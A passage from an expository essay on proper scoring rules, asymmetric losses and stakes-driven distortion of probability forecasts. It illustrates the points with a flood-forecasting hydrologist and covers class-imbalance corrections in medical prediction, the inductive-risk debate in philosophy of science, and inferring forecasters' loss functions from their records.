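Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, connected proper scores to the cost-loss model. For a user with cost-loss ratio q who loses 1 if the event occurs without protection, needless protection wastes q and a missed event has a net loss of 1 − q. A user who trusts the reported probability x protects when x is above q.

If the event happens, the users who suffer are those with ratios at or above x, who didn't protect. If it doesn't happen, they are the users with ratios below x, who did. Let m(q) be the weight on users with ratio q. The forecaster's penalty is then

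∫ₓ¹ (1 − q)m(q) dq if the event happens, and ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq if it doesn't.

Apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form, and every choice of non-negative weights gives a proper score. Equal weights produce half the squared error, which is (1 − x)²/2 if the event happens and x²/2 if it does not. Weights of 1/[q(1 − q)] produce the logarithmic score, which therefore puts heavy weight on users with ratios near 0 or 1.

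Levinstein interprets the weight m(q) as the probability of facing a decision with threshold q, multiplied by the amount at stake in it. In his example of a house fire, somebody buying insurance cares a good deal whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%, so the weights near zero should be high. But hardly any decision depends on whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million, so the weights shouldn't keep rising as q approaches zero, the way the logarithmic score's weights do.

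The decomposition also shows why stakes can't change the best report. Exaggeration harms only users whose ratio q lies between the credence and the report, and with a credence of 5% each of them expects to lose q − 0.05. Weighting these losses can make the total very large but never negative, so exaggeration can't improve the expected score. The same argument applies to understatement.

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) extends this to decisions with any number of options. The forecaster's penalty is the loss of a user who takes the best action for the reported probabilities. An honest report leads that user to the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecaster's own beliefs, so no other report can have a lower expected penalty. This holds however large or lopsided the losses are.

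### Asymmetric scores that stay proper

*Evaluating Probabilities* (Winkler, 1994) developed a family of asymmetric proper scores. Under the usual symmetric scores, a well-calibrated forecaster's expected score is worst at a probability of one-half. But somebody who knows nothing about today's weather should forecast a rare event at its usual frequency, not 50%. According to *Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice* (2016), Winkler wanted to account for this difference in knowledge rather than for unequal losses from errors. The same construction can serve both purposes.

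*Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020) sets out the quadratic version. It uses a baseline probability c, such as 5% if the waterfront floods on 5% of days. The score is the baseline's squared error minus the report's, divided by (1 − c)² if the report is above c and by c² otherwise. Reporting the baseline always scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1 whether or not there is a flood.

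On the waterfront, the hydrologist gave a 62% chance of flooding on some days and 2% on the rest. With a baseline of 5%, the expected score is 0.36 on both kinds of day, because each forecast moves three-fifths of the way from the baseline to certainty (100% for the first kind, 0% for the second). Under ordinary squared error, the expected improvements over the baseline are 0.325 and 0.0009, so skill in identifying a safe day adds very little to the measured improvement.

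The new score is still proper. On either side of the baseline the divisor is constant, so moving the report towards a credence on that side always raises the expected score. A report on the opposite side of the baseline from the credence is further from the credence than the baseline is, so its expected score is below the zero that the forecaster would get by reporting the baseline.

In Schervish's terms, this score gives 361 times as much weight to users with ratios below 5% as to users with ratios above it. The next table shows how much a hydrologist with a credence of 5% expects to lose by reporting a different probability.

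| Report | Squared error | Logarithmic score | Winkler's score, baseline 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0016 | 0.041 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32% | 0.073 | 0.22 | 0.081 |

When a hydrologist believes the chance of a flood is 5%, reporting 32% instead adds about 46 times as much to the expected penalty under squared error as reporting 1% does. Under Winkler's score, reporting 1% adds eight times as much as reporting 32%. A town that fears missed floods can therefore penalise understatement heavily and still give the hydrologist a reason to report 5%.

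The choice of score can greatly affect how imperfect forecasters rank. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, applied a wide range of proper scores to forecasts of world events and found that the conclusions varied widely. A town choosing between two hydrologists should therefore score them with weights that reflect its residents' decisions, and stakes can legitimately influence those weights.

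### How 5% becomes 32%

Winkler's score weights an error by where the report lies between 0 and 1. Weighting it by what happens afterwards has a different effect. Suppose the town applies quad-quad loss to the hydrologist's probability, with a = 9 and b = 1. The penalty is 9(1 − x)² if the river floods and x² if it doesn't. In general, the expected penalty is

ap(1 − x)² + b(1 − p)x².

Setting the slope to zero gives ap(1 − x) = b(1 − p)x, which rearranges to

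x/(1 − x) = (a/b) × p/(1 − p).

The left side is the reported odds and p/(1 − p) is the odds the hydrologist believes, so the best report is the believed odds multiplied by the loss ratio, which is 9 here. A credence of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, which become 9 to 19, or 32%. A credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, which become 9 to 99, or 8%.

| Credence | Ratio 9 | Ratio 99 | Ratio 9,999 | Ratio 1,000,000 |
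|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 32% | 84% | 99.8% | 99.998% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |

As the ratio grows, the best report approaches 1 for every credence above zero. At a ratio of a million, a forecaster who thinks a disaster has a 1% chance and one who thinks it has a 50% chance both report near-certainty. They are like the mechanics who promised ten days whatever probability they gave the long repair, except that the forecasters are predicting a yes-or-no event.

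A reader who knows the ratio is 9 can divide the odds by it and recover 5% from 32%. Without the ratio, 32% could come from a credence of 32% with equal weights, 5% with a ratio of 9, or 0.5% with a ratio of about 94.

This result holds for any strictly proper score, not only squared error. If we multiply the score by a when the event happens and by b when it doesn't, the expected score for a forecaster with credence p is proportional to the unweighted expected score for someone with credence ap/[ap + b(1 − p)], so that figure is the best report. Weighting the score by outcome therefore has the same effect on the report as changing the belief.

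### Evidence from medical prediction

Medical researchers often make this adjustment when they build models to predict rare conditions. If 10% of the patients in the data have the disease, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is right 90% of the time. Many researchers respond by balancing the two groups before training. They can discard healthy patients at random (undersampling), duplicate sick ones (oversampling), or create artificial sick patients by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). Including nine copies of each sick patient has the same effect on the training loss as giving each one nine times the weight. If the formula is right, the balanced model should predict a 32% risk for a patient whose risk is 5%.

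van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three methods with logistic regression. Their simulations covered 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 patients in the training data, between 3 and 24 predictors, and events in 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. They ran each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new cases.

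They measured bias with the calibration intercept, the amount to add to a model's log odds to make its predictions right on average. If balancing multiplies the odds as the formula implies, the intercept should roughly equal the negative logarithm of the multiplier.

| Share of patients with the event | Odds multiplier | Intercept the formula predicts | Median intercepts after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
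| 30% | 2.3 | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | 9 | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | 99 | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

The models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing didn't help the models rank patients by risk either. It never raised the median AUC, which is the probability that a model estimates a higher risk for a random patient with the event than for one without.

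The team also used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, about 20% of which were malignant. With a threshold of 50%, the unbalanced logistic model detected only 31% of the malignant tumours in the test data, while correctly classifying 96% of the benign ones. Results like this lead people to balance their data. At the same threshold, balanced models detected roughly 70 to 75% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 74 to 78% of the benign ones. Lowering the unbalanced model's threshold to 19% gave results in the same range.

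This is because, according to the formula, balancing multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. The ranking of patients stays the same, so a 50% threshold after balancing selects the same people as a lower threshold before it. With a ratio of 9 to 1, the equivalent threshold is 10%, which is also C/L for a user whose net loss from a missed event is nine times the cost of needless protection. The unbalanced model with the lower threshold still provides usable probabilities for doctors and patients who would choose a different threshold. In the tumour data, using the balanced models to select patients for treatment at thresholds of 30% or more was worse than treating nobody, by a measure that counts both missed cancers and needless treatment.

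Results vary more for other kinds of model. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 scenarios with six algorithms and then predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. Balancing usually made the models overestimate risk. Random forests, which average many decision trees, often stayed well calibrated after oversampling in the simulations, but not with the real patients. Balancing slightly improved ranking for random forests and support vector machines when events were rare. Correcting the intercept afterwards removed the average bias but couldn't fix predictions that were too extreme or too moderate.

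In the largest test so far, *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues retrained models on ten real clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. All three methods typically left the AUC about the same or slightly lower, and they raised the median squared error of the probabilities by 0.029 to 0.080. In one model for undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of the sample, oversampling left the AUC at 0.83 but increased the squared error from 0.027 to 0.162. The calibration intercept fell from −0.20 to −3.27, close to the −3.18 that the formula predicts. The only clear gain in ranking came from undersampling, which raised the AUC of a model for low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91 but also raised its squared error from 0.016 to 0.118.

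Koch Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data and adjusting the threshold, although they didn't compare thresholds themselves. If someone already has a model trained on balanced data, they can often correct its predictions. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) derived such a correction in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, and it generally improved calibration without reducing the AUC.

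These experiments changed the training data, not the loss function, so they are indirect evidence about weighted losses. For logistic regression, the two changes should be nearly equivalent. *Leveraging machine learning models to forecast pediatric allergic rhinitis exacerbation risk* used a weighted logistic regression and reports only mild miscalibration, which standard recalibration reduced. The expected distortion depends on how unequal the weights are.

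### Rewards outside the score

The proofs assume that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. Suppose the hydrologist pays K per unit of squared error, and also faces blame worth B(1 − x) if the river floods, so that a lower forecast brings more blame. The best report is then

x = p + pB/(2K),

up to a maximum of 1. With a credence of 5% and B equal to 10.8K, that is 32%. Here the size of the score does matter. If the town multiplies K by ten and the blame stays the same, the best report falls to 7.7%.

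Larger rewards can also make reports less honest. Suppose the hydrologist receives K times (1 − squared error) in dollars, has no other money, and values money by its square root. With a credence of 5%, the best report is about 10.5%, because moving towards the middle reduces the risk of a very small payment. If K is small compared with the hydrologist's savings, the best report stays close to 5%. The town could avoid the problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, because expected utility is proportional to the chance of winning.

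Levinstein's version of the theorem also assumes that beliefs don't affect the event, but published forecasts sometimes do. Suppose a reservoir operator releases more water when the reported risk is higher, so that a report of x reduces the chance of a flood from 30% to 30% × (1 − x). Only a report of 23% matches the chance that results from it. But the report with the lowest expected squared error is 28%, because a higher report makes the outcome easier to predict. After publishing that report, the hydrologist should believe that the chance is 22%. The town could instead ask for the chance of a flood given that the operator does nothing, but it could score that forecast only when the operator does nothing.

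### When nobody is left to keep score

Human extinction is a harder case, because nobody could collect the penalty for having given it too low a probability. Under squared error, the forecaster still pays x² if humanity survives. If it doesn't, the report makes no difference to what the forecaster pays. The part of the expected penalty that depends on the report is therefore

(1 − p)x²,

which is smallest at x = 0 for any credence below 1. The logarithmic score gives the same answer, and so does every other strictly proper score, because the penalty when the event doesn't happen always rises with the report. This is outcome weighting with a = 0, which multiplies the odds by zero. Raising the stakes can't help, since a million times an uncollected penalty is still nothing.

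A long record doesn't help either. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% a year. One forecaster reports 1% every year and another reports zero. There is a 61% chance that people survive fifty years to compare them, and if they do, the forecaster who reported zero will have a perfect score. Forecasters therefore have an incentive to understate the risk, whereas outcome weighting with a high loss ratio exaggerates it.

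Paying the forecaster in advance is a partial solution. A forecaster who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction within a year could accept $100 now and promise to repay up to $105.26 if humanity survives. But ordinary interest could explain most of that difference, and for a risk of 0.1% the premium would be only ten cents. Judges can also score the forecaster on smaller disasters that leave survivors. That record is evidence of skill, but it can't show that the forecaster was equally candid about extinction, which would leave nobody to score the forecast.

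Scoring fails here, but the case for reporting the credence doesn't depend on it. A government must decide how much to spend on preventing extinction before the outcome is known, and it needs the probability so that it can apply its own view of the loss. A forecaster who shares the government's aims and expects it to respond sensibly minimises expected loss by reporting the credence.

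## Can an estimate be free of judgments about stakes?

The case for reporting the credence assumes that an expert can form one without judging the stakes. Philosophers of science have debated this assumption since the 1950s. The debate is about inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

### How much evidence is enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its classic form:

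1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of doing science.

Rudner wanted an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist. A defender of value-free science can accept that people use values to choose research topics, because that choice comes before the weighing of evidence. The defender can also accept that scientists have prejudices, because a better scientist would avoid them.

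Rudner's examples come from quality control. A manufacturer needs stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, works out how strong the evidence must be for someone who maximizes expected utility. In a simple case, this comes down to the cost-loss rule. If selling a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as destroying a safe one, the manufacturer should accept that the drug is safe only when the probability is above 99.9%. If selling faulty buckles is nine times as bad as scrapping good ones, the threshold is 90%. If the probability is 95% in both cases, the manufacturer should sell the buckles and hold back the drug. Rudner is clearly right about decisions like these, but the stakes affect only the threshold and leave the probability unchanged.

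### Reporting probabilities and accepting nothing

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that acceptance requires value judgments and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who might inject a child needs a higher probability of this than a vet who might inject a pet monkey. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both will therefore use the wrong standard for one of them. Using the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for the vet. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own standard to it, just as the bookshop and the boatyard could both use the same 5%.

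Rudner had anticipated this move. He argued that stating that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, which requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that it isn't a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He still considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view doesn't resemble ordinary science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations without attaching probabilities to them.

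Who is right depends on what the probability means. A hydrologist can have a credence of 5%, and bet accordingly, without accepting any hypothesis about that credence. But if "5%" means the probability the evidence supports, it is a claim that could be wrong, and Rudner's rejoinder is stronger.

Even then, the hydrologist may be able to average over the possible mistakes. If a full analysis is equally likely to support 2% or 8%, the hydrologist's credence is 5%, and the café's expected loss without barriers is $500. The café's owner needs only the average, so the hydrologist doesn't have to decide which mistake would be worse. This works only if the hydrologist can weight the possibilities. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, has recently renewed the defence of Jeffrey's reply, and also sees a tension between principles of science ethics and letting values influence scientific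 judgments.

### Choices that come before the probability

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in the 2000s, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and other work, and extended it to earlier stages of research. One of Douglas's main examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer. Scientists had to choose a significance level and decide how to read ambiguous data. They also had to choose between a model in which doses below some threshold are harmless and one in which the risk is proportional to the dose.

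An invented experiment shows how much such choices can matter. Of 100 rats given a chemical, 10 develop clear tumours and 8 have growths that might or might not be tumours. Untreated rats have none. If people respond as rats do and receive a thousandth of the dose, the estimated number of cancers per million people is:

| | Count only clear tumours | Count the doubtful growths too |
|---|---|---|
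| Risk proportional to dose | 100 | 180 |
| Small doses harmless | 0 | 0 |

Someone who feared missing a carcinogen could choose the options that lead to 180, and someone who feared needless regulation could choose those that lead to zero. Either could then report the result as a probability, as Jeffrey recommends, and readers wouldn't see the choice behind it.

The scientists could use credences here as well. If each doubtful growth has a 50% chance of being a tumour, the expected number of tumours is 14. If the proportional model has a 70% chance of being right, the estimate is 98 cancers per million. Setting these credences requires judgments about tissue and biology, but not about the harm from a mistake.

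It may be impossible to free an estimate of judgments about stakes when it comes from a complicated model. *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* (Parker, 2014) examines an argument for this by the philosopher Eric Winsberg. Climate scientists derive probabilities from the spread of results across models that many people have built over decades. Those people had to make decisions such as which physical processes to add first, and social priorities influenced some of them. The effects of these decisions interact, so no one can now work out how each one changed the final probability and correct for it.

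Parker replies that the modeling decisions often had practical causes. A team may have added one process to its model first because it already had the computer code. This weakens the claim that ethics shaped the models, but it doesn't make the resulting probabilities more reliable, because they would still depend on which code was available.

Parker's other reply seems stronger. Scientists don't understand the climate well enough to justify a probability of 38% rather than 37%, so they should report something coarser, which is less sensitive to how people built the models. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged that warming was "likely" to fall between 40% below and 60% above the average model projection. For an average of 3°C, that is 1.8 to 4.8°C. The IPCC might have made the same judgment with a somewhat different set of models. Values may still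 have some influence, but Menon and Stegenga (2023) argue in *Sisyphean science* that value freedom is worth pursuing even if scientists can't fully attain it.

### Hedging until the statement is safe

Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can avoid value-laden choices by making the uncertainty explicit. In the rat example, they could report a range of 0 to 180 cancers per million and list the assumptions behind each figure. If even that is too definite, they could report only that they can't rule out harm. Betz thinks scientists can always weaken a statement until it is as certain as the facts policy makers take for granted, such as that coal burns. Scientists then have no practical risk of error to weigh. He defends the value-free ideal because he wants democratically legitimate institutions, rather than a handful of experts, to set a society's goals.

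His model is the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. These range from barely understanding a process, in which case scientists should say so, to being able to give a full probability distribution. This goes beyond Jeffrey, who considered only probabilities.

Douglas objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be inaccurate, and that calling it accurate enough is a moral judgment about the consequences of error. Betz answers that this is true of some hedged statements but not all.

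He seems to be right about that, but the safest statements are often the least useful. "A flood is possible" is true but doesn't help any of the three businesses on the waterfront. If the range is 2% to 8%, the bookshop should protect itself and the boatyard should not, because their thresholds are 1% and 30%. A range of 0% to 60% is less likely to be wrong, but it includes both thresholds, so neither business can tell what to do. Someone has to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety. A fixed convention, such as always giving a 90% interval, would at least stop individual experts from adjusting the width to suit the stakes.

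### Two boxes for one credence

Coarse categories reduce the effect of earlier choices, but they require a new choice. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, Steele (2012) revives Rudner's conclusion by arguing that scientific advisers cannot avoid value judgments when they convert their beliefs into the coarse scale on which they have to report.

Suppose a hydrologist has to tick either "unlikely" or "very unlikely" on a form about a possible flood. Their credence is somewhere between 2% and 8%, and they can't narrow it further. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" means 0 to 33% and "very unlikely" means 0 to 10%, so both labels fit, but "very unlikely" is better because it is more informative. As Parker interprets the scale, ticking "unlikely" would also imply that the hydrologist has no reason to favour 5% over 30%. If the hydrologist ticks "unlikely" anyway because a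 flood would be terrible, readers can't tell that the reason was caution.

The choice is harder if the boxes don't overlap. Suppose "very unlikely" means below 5% and "unlikely" means 5 to 33%, so the hydrologist's range crosses the boundary. Readers treat each box as its midpoint, 2.5% or 19%. A clinic can protect itself for $300 and a guesthouse for $1,000, and each would otherwise lose $10,000 in a flood. Both protect themselves if the hydrologist ticks "unlikely", but neither does if the hydrologist ticks "very unlikely".

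| Chance of a flood | Total expected expense after "unlikely" | Total expected expense after "very unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,300 | $400 |
| 5% | $1,300 | $1,000 |
| 8% | $1,300 | $1,600 |

"Unlikely" is the better box only if the chance is above 6.5%, a figure within the hydrologist's range. The choice also depends on how much weight each party's losses get. If a dollar lost by the clinic counts as much as three lost by the guesthouse, because patients would suffer, the break-even chance falls to 4.75%. At a chance of 5%, "unlikely" would then be a better choice than "very unlikely".

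This supports Steele's conclusion, but the problem comes from the form. The hydrologist's credence is between 2% and 8% throughout. If the form had room for "2% to 8%", the guesthouse could see that protection isn't worth buying, and the clinic could decide for itself how cautious to be. If there is room for only one number, the form could give 8%, labeled as an upper bound. Every scale involves some rounding, but rounding to the nearest 1% would mislead far fewer users than these two boxes.

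### Should the credence itself depend on the stakes?

Stakes should affect how long experts investigate and how they report, but it doesn't follow that stakes should affect their credence.

Suppose the hydrologist's credence is 5% and a survey of the levee would change it to either 1% or 9%, with equal probability. Without the survey, the café's expected cost is $500 with or without barriers. With the survey, the café would go unprotected if the credence fell to 1%, for an expected loss of $100, and pay $500 for barriers if it rose to 9%. Its expected cost is then $300, so the survey is worth up to $200 to the café. If all the sums were a hundred times smaller, the survey would be worth only $2. The stakes therefore determine whether to commission the survey, but the two possible results average 5% whatever the stakes are, and only the survey's findings can change the credence.

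Dressel discusses the objection that letting values influence findings is wishful thinking. How bad a flood would be isn't evidence of whether one is coming. Many critics of value-free science, including Douglas, take this problem seriously. Dressel concludes that a perfect scientist doesn't have to use ethical values in scientific decisions but sometimes should, for example when choosing a model. The stakes then change the threshold for using the model, not the probability that it will give true results. Values may also help define the question, such as what counts as a harmful flood, but once the definition is settled, estimating the probability requires no further value judgment.

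Some philosophers nevertheless hold that rational confidence can depend on what is at stake. That would explain why a person who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to be safe as unsafe will happily bet $1 that it is safe at even odds but may refuse to bet $1,000. Jeffrey's simpler explanation is that money isn't a reliable measure of value when the sums are large. Someone with $1,050 and logarithmic utility should accept the small bet and refuse the large one, with a credence of 80% both times.

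A better case for stakes-sensitive credence starts from evidence that supports only a range. If the evidence favours no number between 2% and 8% over another, an expert can use 8% when a mistake would be serious and 2% when it wouldn't without contradicting it. But an agency that did this would be easy to exploit. Using 2% for small stakes, it would sell a thousand separate bets, each paying $1 if the river floods, for 2 cents each. Using 8% for large stakes, it would buy a single bet paying $1,000 on the same flood for $80. The payouts cancel out, so the agency loses $60 whether or not the river floods. It could avoid this by treating the thousand small bets as one large one, but then its credence would rise as the bets accumulated, although it had learned nothing new about the river. It is safer to keep the range as the belief and choose a cautious number within it only for a particular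 decision.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a more extreme caution for cases where nobody can justify any prior probabilities. His minimax rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, this amounts to maximizing expected utility with the least favourable prior probabilities. The boatyard's owner would hire the crane, as if the chance of a flood were at least 30%. A reservoir operator on the same river who loses money in dry weather would prepare for a drought. Jeffrey objected that anyone who believed such probabilities would be assuming that nature is sensitive to each person's likes and dislikes. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes the right way to act, but he knew of no good account of when. The boatyard's owner could follow Wald's rule and still believe that the chance of a flood is 5%.

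## Can hidden caution be detected in past forecasts?

Suppose a town has a long record of a hydrologist's forecasts and of how high the river rose, but nobody wrote down whether the forecasts were means or included a safety margin. If the river usually crested below the forecast, the hydrologist may have been cautious or may have been wrong about the river. The record alone can't fully separate these explanations.

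Economists have the same problem with professional forecasters. They have often taken persistent bias as a sign of irrationality, an inference Zellner objected to. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) asked how much of this apparent irrationality would disappear if forecasters disliked errors in one direction more than errors in the other.

### Working back from the errors to the loss

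Their method assumes that the forecaster is rational and then looks for the asymmetry that would make the errors unpredictable. For example, under lin-lin loss, where a and b are the losses per unit of underprediction and overprediction, the best forecast is the quantile at a/(a + b). Outcomes should therefore fall below a rational forecaster's predictions that share of the time, so the simplest estimate of a/(a + b) is the observed share. If the river crested below the forecast on 180 of 200 days, the estimate is 90%, which implies a loss ratio of 9 to 1.

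Quad-quad loss penalizes squared errors, so the estimate also depends on the sizes of the errors. It is the sum of the overpredictions divided by the sum of all the absolute errors. If the hydrologist's overpredictions add up to 900 cm and the underpredictions to 100 cm, the estimate is 0.9, which is again a ratio of 9 to 1.

Nearly every record fits some ratio, so finding that ratio doesn't test whether the forecaster was rational. To test that, a researcher needs at least one more piece of information that the forecaster had at the time, which econometricians call an instrument. Suppose the instrument is whether it rained the day before. If the river crested below the forecast on 90% of days both after rain and after dry weather, a ratio of 9 to 1 fits both. If the shares were 99% after rain and 60% after dry weather, no single ratio would fit, and with enough data the test would reject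 rationality.

A hydrologist who always added 25.6 cm would fail such a test. That margin is right for a ratio of 9 to 1 when the standard deviation is 20 cm. But the river would stay below the forecast 99.5% of the time when the standard deviation is 10 cm, and only 74% of the time when it is 40 cm. The hydrologist with LINEX loss would also fail, despite forecasting optimally for that loss, because the optimal percentile rises with the uncertainty. A rejection therefore means that either the forecaster isn't rational or the researcher has assumed the wrong kind of loss.

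### Budget deficits and economic growth

In another 2005 paper, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann applied the method to IMF and OECD forecasts of government budget balances. Whether they rejected rationality could depend heavily on whether they allowed the loss to be asymmetric. For some countries, underpredicting a deficit appeared to be up to three times as costly as overpredicting one. (The data record balances as surpluses, which reverses the signs. An underpredicted deficit is an overpredicted balance, so a ratio of three to one shows up as a share of 25%, not 75%.)

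These estimates are very imprecise because the samples had only about 25 observations. If 18 of 24 outcomes fall on the same side of the forecast, the estimated ratio is 3 to 1, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 58% to 92%, which corresponds to ratios from about 1.4 to 12. With so little data, the test will also often miss irrationality, so a failure to reject rationality is only weak evidence that a forecaster was rational.

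*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* covers forecasts of US nominal output growth by 108 forecasters who each took part in at least 20 quarters of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Ninety of them underpredicted growth on average, and the mean error across all 108 was 0.6 percentage points a year. A standard test rejected unbiasedness for 29 of the 108 at the 5% level.

Elliott and colleagues then tested rationality under quad-quad loss with seven different sets of instruments. When they assumed symmetric loss, they rejected rationality at the 5% level for between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters. When they allowed asymmetry, two of the sets led to 7 and 5 rejections, about as many as chance would produce if all the forecasters were rational. Most estimates of a/(a + b) were between 0.3 and 0.5. An estimate of 0.4 means that overpredicting growth causes one and a half times the loss of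 underpredicting it by the same amount.

The modest size of this asymmetry supports their explanation, because a ratio of fifty to one would have been hard to believe. Under quad-quad loss, a rational forecaster's average error equals 1 − 2a/(a + b) times the average absolute error. When a/(a + b) is 0.4, this multiplier is a fifth, so a forecaster whose absolute errors average 3 percentage points would underpredict growth by 0.6 points on average. Mild caution is therefore enough to produce a bias like the one in the survey.

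The standard test can pass a bad forecaster. Suppose someone deliberately leans 0.6 points low but is also 0.6 points too optimistic about the economy. The two cancel, so the average error is zero and the forecasts look unbiased. Elliott and colleagues calculate that a mistake of 3.5 standard errors could be virtually undetectable if the loss were asymmetric enough to offset it.

The best evidence for the caution explanation would be that forecasters with more to lose from one kind of error lean further away from it. Elliott and colleagues looked for this in the Livingston survey, which records where each forecaster works. They expected academics to have less reason for bias than people forecasting for a company. The academics' estimates were closer to one-half, the value for symmetric loss. At the 10% level, the test rejected rationality with symmetric loss for none of the 6 academics, 1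 of the 12 industry forecasters and 6 of the 15 bankers. This is the right kind of evidence, but there is little of it, and Elliott and colleagues call it "by no means conclusive".

### Many losses fit the same forecasts

Even if a forecaster is rational and always reports the same quantile, converting that quantile into a loss ratio requires a further assumption. Lin-lin loss is only one of the loss functions that make a given quantile the optimal forecast, and the others can look very different.

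Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, show this with loss functions that raise the forecast and the outcome to a power before comparing them. The next table gives the loss when the outcome is 1 and the two sides have equal weights.

| Power | Loss if the forecast is 0 | Loss if the forecast is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
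| 1 (lin-lin) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3.50 |

The median is the best forecast in every row. Someone who always reports medians could therefore worry more about forecasting too low, more about forecasting too high, or equally about both.

To see whether this matters in practice, Lieli and colleagues returned to the IMF's forecasts of the French budget deficit, using data for 1980 to 2000. They estimated the quantile level at 0.46 with a power of 0.25, 0.45 with a power of 1 and 0.33 with a power of 3. Each estimate had a standard error of 0.11, and none differed significantly from one-half at the 5% level. But the corresponding losses are asymmetric in different directions, so the forecasts can't show which error the IMF wanted to avoid.

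A researcher can rule out the other powers by assuming that the loss depends only on the size and direction of the error. Lieli and colleagues complain that people who estimate losses rarely defend this assumption. It may well be false for budgets. If a government has a legal deficit limit of 3% of GDP, an error that hides a breach could matter far more than an error of the same size elsewhere.

Restricting what forecasters can report sometimes reveals more about their losses. Suppose a river will crest at either 1 or 3 metres, with a 55% chance of 3. Two hydrologists with different losses would both report the mean, 2.1 metres, if they could name any number. The first uses squared error. The second uses the loss from the general formula for the mean with φ(x) = x³, under which forecasting 3 metres when the river crests at 1 metre is 1.4 times as bad as the reverse. If they have to report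 either 1 or 3, the first reports 3 and the second reports 1. This doesn't work for losses that lead forecasters to report the same quantile, because a quantile can always be one of the possible outcomes, so they can still report it under the restriction.

### Estimating the percentile instead

Because of this ambiguity, Schmidt and colleagues estimate only which functional the forecaster reported. They let the functional vary with circumstances, so a forecaster might report the 40th percentile in a slump and the 60th in a boom.

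They applied this to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of real GDP growth one quarter ahead, from 1969 to 2012. For forecasts made near the end of the previous quarter, a single percentile fitted adequately. It was the 59th, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, so these forecasts leaned slightly high. For forecasts made near the middle of that quarter, a single percentile fitted poorly, and the estimated percentile rose with the forecast. Their coefficients imply that a forecast of zero growth was at about the 46th percentile and one of 6% at about the 71st. For negative growth, the evidence of a lean was inconclusive except in extreme cases.

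Their other example is rain in London, using 2,192 daily forecasts from the European weather centre's model. The many completely dry days cause problems for quantiles, so they used expectiles, the optimal forecasts under quad-quad loss. Here too the estimated level rose with the forecast, from about 0.42 at 1 mm to 0.70 at 10 mm. If this came from quad-quad loss, underprediction would be penalised 2.3 times as heavily as overprediction at the 10 mm forecast.

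Attributing a loss function to a computer model would be odd, although Schmidt and colleagues point out that experts tune many parts of it by hand. Both examples also have a simpler explanation. If forecasts overreact to noisy data, the high ones will be too high and the low ones too low. Suppose the data justify a normal distribution for growth with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and an economist overreacts and forecasts 6%. That forecast is at the 69th percentile, as it would be if the economist had aimed high on purpose.

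Estimating a functional doesn't remove every ambiguity either. In a simulation with normal distributions, Schmidt and colleagues constructed forecasts a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. Each is both the 40th percentile and the 0.35 expectile of its distribution. Under lin-lin loss, the forecaster would seem to weigh overprediction 1.5 times as heavily as underprediction, and under quad-quad loss 1.85 times. The gap between these ratios widens as forecasts move further from the mean. The hydrologist's forecast of 117.2 cm fits a ratio of about 4 to 1 under lin-lin loss and 9 to 1 under quad-quad.

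### Newer estimates and the choice of instruments

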